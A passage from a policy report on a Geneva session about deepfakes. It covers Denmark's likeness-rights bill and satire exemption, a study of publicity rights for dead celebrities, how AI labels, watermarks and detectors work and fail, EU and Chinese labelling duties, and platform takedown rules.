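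Other governments support the aim of protecting people against replicas more than the method. Karttunen reports that ministers from every EU country except Hungary signed a declaration that citizens must have protection against replicas made without their consent. But several governments said that deepfakes raise problems beyond copyright.

Teilmann-Lock also questioned whether the police and courts had the capacity to enforce the new rules. The police may have only a small role, because the 2025 draft did not apply the Copyright Act's criminal penalties. Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* explains that victims would have to bring civil claims themselves. France and Italy chose criminal law instead. According to IP Helpdesk, the French offence covers a fake of someone's image or words only if it is neither obviously artificial nor identified as artificial.

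### The trouble with satire

The October 2026 bill would still allow satire, parody and political criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The think tank Justitia had objected to that qualification in the earlier draft because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". A parliamentary question in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* raised this concern with the minister and asked whether the government had documented any case of deepfakes threatening Danish democracy.

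Stampe has said that the line will be difficult to draw and that the courts must draw it. She told reporters that someone had turned her profile picture into a video in which she appeared to speak. She said such a video might end with the word "satire" or appear on a satire page, but she still found it deeply intrusive. Her reaction is understandable, but it illustrates Justitia's worry. It is most important that people can satirize politicians, and section 73a would give each politician a personal ground for complaint. The American bill carries less of this risk because it exempts satire whether or not it is also misinformation.

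Section 65a has no satire clause of its own in the text that Teilmann-Lock presented. Someone who used AI to parody a singer's stage act might satisfy the exception in section 73a and still need another exception in the Copyright Act.

### Evidence from dead celebrities

Alexander Cuntz presented an attempt to measure the economic effects of such rights. The underlying paper, *Elvis' Ghost or Digital Replica?* (Cuntz, Lutes and Sahli, 2025), uses the fact that five American states introduced publicity rights for the dead at different times: Hawaii in 2009, Alabama and Virginia in 2015, Arkansas in 2016 and New York in 2021. Celebrities who died after the change in their state left a full publicity right, and those who died earlier left none.

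The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much an outcome changes in one group with how much it changes in the other, so that lasting differences between the groups, such as one being more famous, cancel out. The method assumes that the outcome would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups.

In theory, either group could do better. Heirs with an exclusive right have more reason to promote the celebrity, but they can also block the unofficial merchandise and tributes that keep a name alive. Cuntz reported that celebrities without the right had 15% lower search visibility, which suggests that the first effect is stronger. The results for YouTube and Google Shopping, which are closer to commerce, were inconclusive.

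Heirs without the right turned to other kinds of IP. Copyright registrations rose by 300–400%, trade mark registrations tripled, and there were 16 times as many takedown notices. Cuntz's slides do not give the starting numbers, which may have been very small. But the increases make sense, because if Elvis Presley's estate could not control his image, it could still earn money from his recordings and guard them more closely. Living people also look for substitutes. World IP Review reported in October 2026 that Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was turning to a trade mark to prevent misuse of her identity.

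The study provides little evidence about AI replicas, since all five legal changes came before the large generative AI services launched in late 2022. For the AI period, it counts takedown complaints that mention "deepfakes". It finds none before September 2022, then growth of 16% a month from October 2022 to January 2024. The study converts this to about 195% a year, but 16% a month compounds to nearly 500%. Part of the growth could reflect the word becoming more popular.

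In the paper, Cuntz and colleagues write that publicity rights "can be welfare improving" because they increase the supply of goods and services connected with a celebrity. In the Geneva slides, Cuntz said only that the rights probably benefit producers, and called for more research on overall welfare. The more cautious conclusion is better because searches show attention, which may have moved from one dead singer to another. Even if an estate earns more, its customers may be paying more for the same T-shirt because the estate can exclude competitors. A full account would also subtract the value of films and tributes that nobody made because the heirs might object.

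Cuntz suggested that without these rights people might eventually invest less in their public image. That would happen only if living performers cared a good deal about what their heirs will earn. The effect is even less relevant to section 73a, because most of the people it would protect have no public image to sell and just don't want to appear in deepfakes.

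## Can IP rights, labels and takedowns prevent deception?

Rights over a face or voice depend on whether the person consented, not on whether the audience believes something false. Deceptive deepfakes are often made without consent, since someone who fabricates a minister's statement is unlikely to have the minister's permission. But a deepfake can also deceive people when the person shown consented to it, or be made without consent and deceive no one.

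Likeness rights protect people from being copied without consent, whether or not the copy deceives anyone. Suppose a mayor approves an avatar of herself, as Wolfram Weimer did in Geneva, and it tells residents that the tap water is safe when tests have shown that it isn't. The video misleads them without breaching any likeness right, because the only person it copies agreed to it. Or suppose a furniture shop clones an actor's voice for a radio advertisement, which clearly says that the voice is an AI imitation and that the actor has not endorsed the shop. The advertisement deceives nobody, but in most American states the actor could probably still sue under the right of publicity.

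Much misinformation also does not imitate any real person. A generated video of a burning warehouse full of ballot papers could disrupt an election, but nobody could claim that it used their likeness.

### Where the law joins consent and falsehood

New York's disclaimer rule for replicas of dead performers addresses only the mistaken belief that the replica was authorized. A viewer who reads the disclaimer may still believe that the events in the film happened.

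In Denmark, whether an imitation is likely to mislead people matters more than the wording of the bill suggests. Section 73a covers only "realistic" imitations, which the explanatory notes in the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the version Denmark sent to the European Commission, define as those that people are likely to confuse with the real person. A copy with neon green skin and pink eyes would probably fall outside the right, while one with discreet fangs might not. The notes also say that an imitation that clearly states that it is digitally generated will not "immediately" cause such confusion. A Danish user who labels a realistic video of a neighbour may therefore not need the neighbour's consent, although a court would have to decide whether the label was clear enough.

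Falsehood also matters to the satire exemption, which has a misinformation limit. The notes list the interests that such misinformation might endanger: life, health, private life, reputation and property. A spoof in which a cloned health minister recommends drinking bleach could lose the exemption because of the danger to viewers. But the right would still belong to the minister, and section 73a would not apply if the minister had agreed to the spoof. The notes also assume that clearly marked satire poses no such danger, so a label is the safest course for a Danish satirist, although it weakens the joke somewhat.

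### How labels work and fail

On the second day, Chijioke Okorie spoke about telling audiences what they are looking at, regardless of who holds rights in the face shown. In *Superpowered by AI*, Okorie listed four ways of doing this: metadata, digital signatures, watermarks and platform labels. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Someone uses a commercial video generator to make a deepfake of an election official announcing that a polling station has closed, and posts it on a social network.

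Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture, such as which tool made it and when. The generator can easily write "made with AI" there, and any program that knows the format can read it. But many services strip metadata when a user uploads a file, and a screen recording creates a new file without it. Anyone with a simple editor can also delete or rewrite it.

A digital signature makes rewriting detectable. The generator computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. But someone can still delete the signature, and a voter who finds none learns little, because most genuine videos have none either. A signature also does not establish that the content is true, since a camera that signs its recordings would also sign a recording of a screen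 playing the deepfake.

A watermark is part of the picture or sound. It can be a visible logo, which people can crop out, or a faint pattern that only software can find. The hidden kind often survives a screenshot or ordinary compression, but adding noise or passing the video through another generator can destroy it. People who run an open model on their own computer can often switch the watermark off. A platform also needs the right detector to check for a watermark, and it may not have one for every generator.

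The platform's label is the only one of the four that most voters would see. To add it, the platform must read one of the other signals, or the uploader must admit that the video is fake. The label is usually lost when someone downloads the video and forwards it in a private message. Labels can also backfire, since people who are used to seeing them may assume that an unlabelled fake is real.

### Detection without the maker's help

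If the maker of a fake has removed every mark, platforms have to look for traces of generation in the content. Da Silva, Gonçalves and Menotti (2026), in *From Deepfake Detection Research to Public Policy*, reported that leading detectors are more than 95% accurate in controlled tests but only 53% to 68% accurate on varied real-world material. That range is only a rough guide, because it is second-hand and the survey's source for the drop is a 2020 paper, which predates today's generators.

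The survey's figures for one detector, NPR, are easier to interpret. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, it scored 0.98 in controlled settings and about 0.53 on a collection of material from online platforms. Da Silva and colleagues also used Google's Gemini to generate a picture of candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election at a barbecue, and the detector rated it "100% real". One picture is weak evidence, but the failure has a plausible cause. Detectors learn to recognise the flaws of the generators in their training data, but newer generators produce different flaws, and compression by social networks hides many of the flaws that detectors could still recognise.

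The errors may also affect some groups more than others. The survey cites research in which detectors trained on unbalanced data systematically mistook genuine images of some groups, such as young Black people, for fakes. A platform that relied on such a detector would more often question the honesty of people in these groups who had posted real pictures of themselves.

### Why Okorie wanted infrastructure

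Okorie argued that law can require labels and punish people who omit them, but cannot make a labelling system work at scale. That takes shared technical standards, registries, computing power, trained staff and money for maintenance. Okorie asked who issues a label, who enforces it, how users see it, and how anyone keeps and audits the metadata over time.

The polling-station video supports this argument. A law could oblige the generator's developer to mark the file, but the voter would see no label if the social network could not read that mark. According to da Silva and colleagues, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court already requires labels on AI-generated content, but there is no standard protocol for who should check a suspected deepfake, which tools they should use or what should happen next.

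IP law could make a modest contribution to preventing deception. Okorie included trade marks and certification among the legal foundations for labelling. A certification mark is a sign that only products meeting a set standard may carry, so the owner of an "authentic footage" mark could sue someone who put it on a fake. Unlike a claim based on a likeness right, this suit would directly target a false statement, but only the one made by the mark.

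### Labelling duties now in force

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025, eight weeks before the session. They require visible labels on content that could mislead the public and hidden labels in the metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about material that appears to be AI-generated, even if it has no label. The rules therefore depend partly on detection, which has the weaknesses described above.

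The European Union's main labelling duties are in Article 50 of its AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in machine-readable form. Those that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes convincing fakes of objects, places and events as well as people, so it could cover the burning warehouse, which likeness rights would not protect against.

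Generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Deepfakes made before August need no label, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains. The European Commission accepts a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to comply, and it published guidelines for companies on 20 July, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*.

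The duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A private prankster who made the polling-station video would probably be exempt, so only the generator's hidden mark would show that the video was fake. A criminal who did have to disclose it would be unlikely to comply. The duties will probably work best on advertisers, broadcasters and software companies, because they can be traced and have something to lose if they don't comply.

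### When should a platform remove a fake?

Sebastian Felix Schwemer, a professor at BI Norwegian Business School, spoke on the third panel about whether Europe's rules for platforms could cope with synthetic media. Schwemer (2025), in *Synthetic content moderation*, began by distinguishing whether content is synthetic from whether it is illegal. An approved dub of a film is synthetic but lawful, while a pirated copy of the original is illegal even though it is authentic. A platform with a perfect deepfake detector would therefore still not know what to remove.

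The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's general law for online services, uses notice and takedown. A platform is not liable for illegal material that users upload if it does not know the material is there. Once it knows, usually because someone has complained, it must act quickly to keep that protection. Governments may not require platforms to monitor everything that users post.

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive is stricter. It makes services directly liable for infringing uploads if they share large amounts of copyright material uploaded by their users. To avoid liability, a service must make its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out specific works that rights holders have identified. After a complaint, it must also try to prevent the same work from reappearing, which lawyers call notice and staydown.

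Denmark's bill would use both systems. It would apply the Danish version of Article 17 to section 65a, which protects performers. According to the bill's notes, this goes further than the directive requires. Section 73a, which protects everyone else, would rely on the DSA. A singer could therefore ask a platform to keep out imitations of her performances, while a teacher would have to report each deepfake as it appeared.

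The singer's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Platforms usually enforce Article 17 by comparing uploads with reference copies from rights holders. This works for a pirated recording, but a new song in a cloned voice matches no existing recording. Schwemer predicted that applying Article 17 would not get easier. He also cited a 2019 case against Facebook, in which the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order the removal of posts equivalent to one already found illegal. Such an order might help the teacher against slightly altered copies, but probably not against an entirely new fake.

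Any automatic system will remove some lawful material and miss some illegal material. In a hypothetical example, users upload 100,000 videos in a day, of which 1,000 are illegal replicas. A filter catches 95% of the illegal videos and wrongly flags 2% of the lawful ones. It removes 950 illegal videos and misses 50, but it also removes 1,980 lawful videos, so about two-thirds of its removals are wrong.

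A more cautious setting might catch 80% of the illegal videos and wrongly flag only 0.2% of the rest. It would remove 198 lawful videos but miss 200 illegal replicas. Overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between the settings, because the first setting classifies about 98% of videos correctly, while a filter that removed nothing would classify 99% correctly.

Schwemer asked how much error is acceptable and against what benchmark. EU law offers only a partial answer. The DSA calls for automated tools reliable enough to keep errors as low as possible, and Article 17 protects quotation, criticism, parody and similar uses. Both give users a way to complain and have a person review the decision. A week-long wrongful removal may be tolerable for a holiday video, but if a platform removes a genuine speech two days before an election, a successful appeal a week later is of very little use. Schwemer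 answered the question of whether the rules were fit for synthetic media with a shrugging emoticon, though he thought they remained relevant and might need adjusting.

Removal is simpler when platforms do not have to decide whether the material is authentic. The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, whether authentic or AI-generated. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid report, as Lindahl explains, although they may still have to judge whether the complaint is honest.

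A takedown may also apply in only one country. Denmark's Ministry of Culture said platforms could be fined for ignoring complaints, but acknowledged that material taken down in Denmark might remain visible in other countries. Local removal may be enough for a teacher whose pupils and neighbours all live in Denmark, but it would help an internationally known singer much less.

### Gabon and the problem of trust

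Labels and takedowns depend on somebody being able to establish what is fake and on the public believing them. In the Gabonese case, forensic specialists who later examined President Bongo's New Year video found no evidence of manipulation, and a stroke in October 2018 could explain his stiffness, so there was probably nothing to label or take down.

A digital signature might have shown that the president's office had released the video unaltered. But his opponents distrusted the office itself, after it had told the public little about his health for months. A public appearance in front of independent journalists would have been more convincing. Da Silva and colleagues similarly concluded that even good detection has limited effect if people don't trust whoever announces the result.

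Ohiro saw weak institutions as a central part of the problem. She argued that most legal frameworks react only after harm has occurred, and that the rules in countries such as India and Nigeria are fragmented. She also blamed corporate lobbying for weakening oversight, citing Brazil's AI bill as an example. She thought detection tools needed strong governance to be effective. That is difficult to achieve, because the countries that most need a trusted institution to settle disputes about a video often lack one. A government with strong powers over misinformation could also use them against its critics.

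Ohiro proposed a Global Misinformation Response Network, but she did not specify in her slides who would run it or what it could do. Such a network might help a small country get a quick opinion from foreign specialists. In Gabon, that could have eased some doubts if people trusted them more than the president's office.

### Should WIPO lead on guidelines?

Seemantani Sharma's "Geneva Guidelines" would be voluntary, so WIPO could start on them without negotiating a treaty. Sharma wanted them to cover labels, watermarks, ownership and cross-border licensing, and to help small companies and start-ups innovate. WIPO is well suited to much of this because it routinely works on ownership and licensing, and its new AI infrastructure project already covers watermarking.

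But Sharma also argued that the debate wrongly treats synthetic media as a copyright issue, when it is a "societal infrastructure issue" involving public trust in information. If so, an IP agency is an odd choice to lead. Deciding what counts as misleading in an election involves electoral authorities, media regulators, courts and human rights bodies, and WIPO has no particular authority over any of them. IP offices and rights holders, its usual constituents, might reasonably care more about unpaid copying than about false videos that copy nobody.

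WIPO could sensibly lead on making labels work across borders, including a common format that platforms can read, and leave others to define misinformation. This project would be smaller than Sharma's, but it would fill part of the gap that Okorie described. The guidelines would still depend on companies choosing to follow them. Developers that already mark their output might welcome a common standard, but the person who made the polling-station video would look for a generator that didn't use it.
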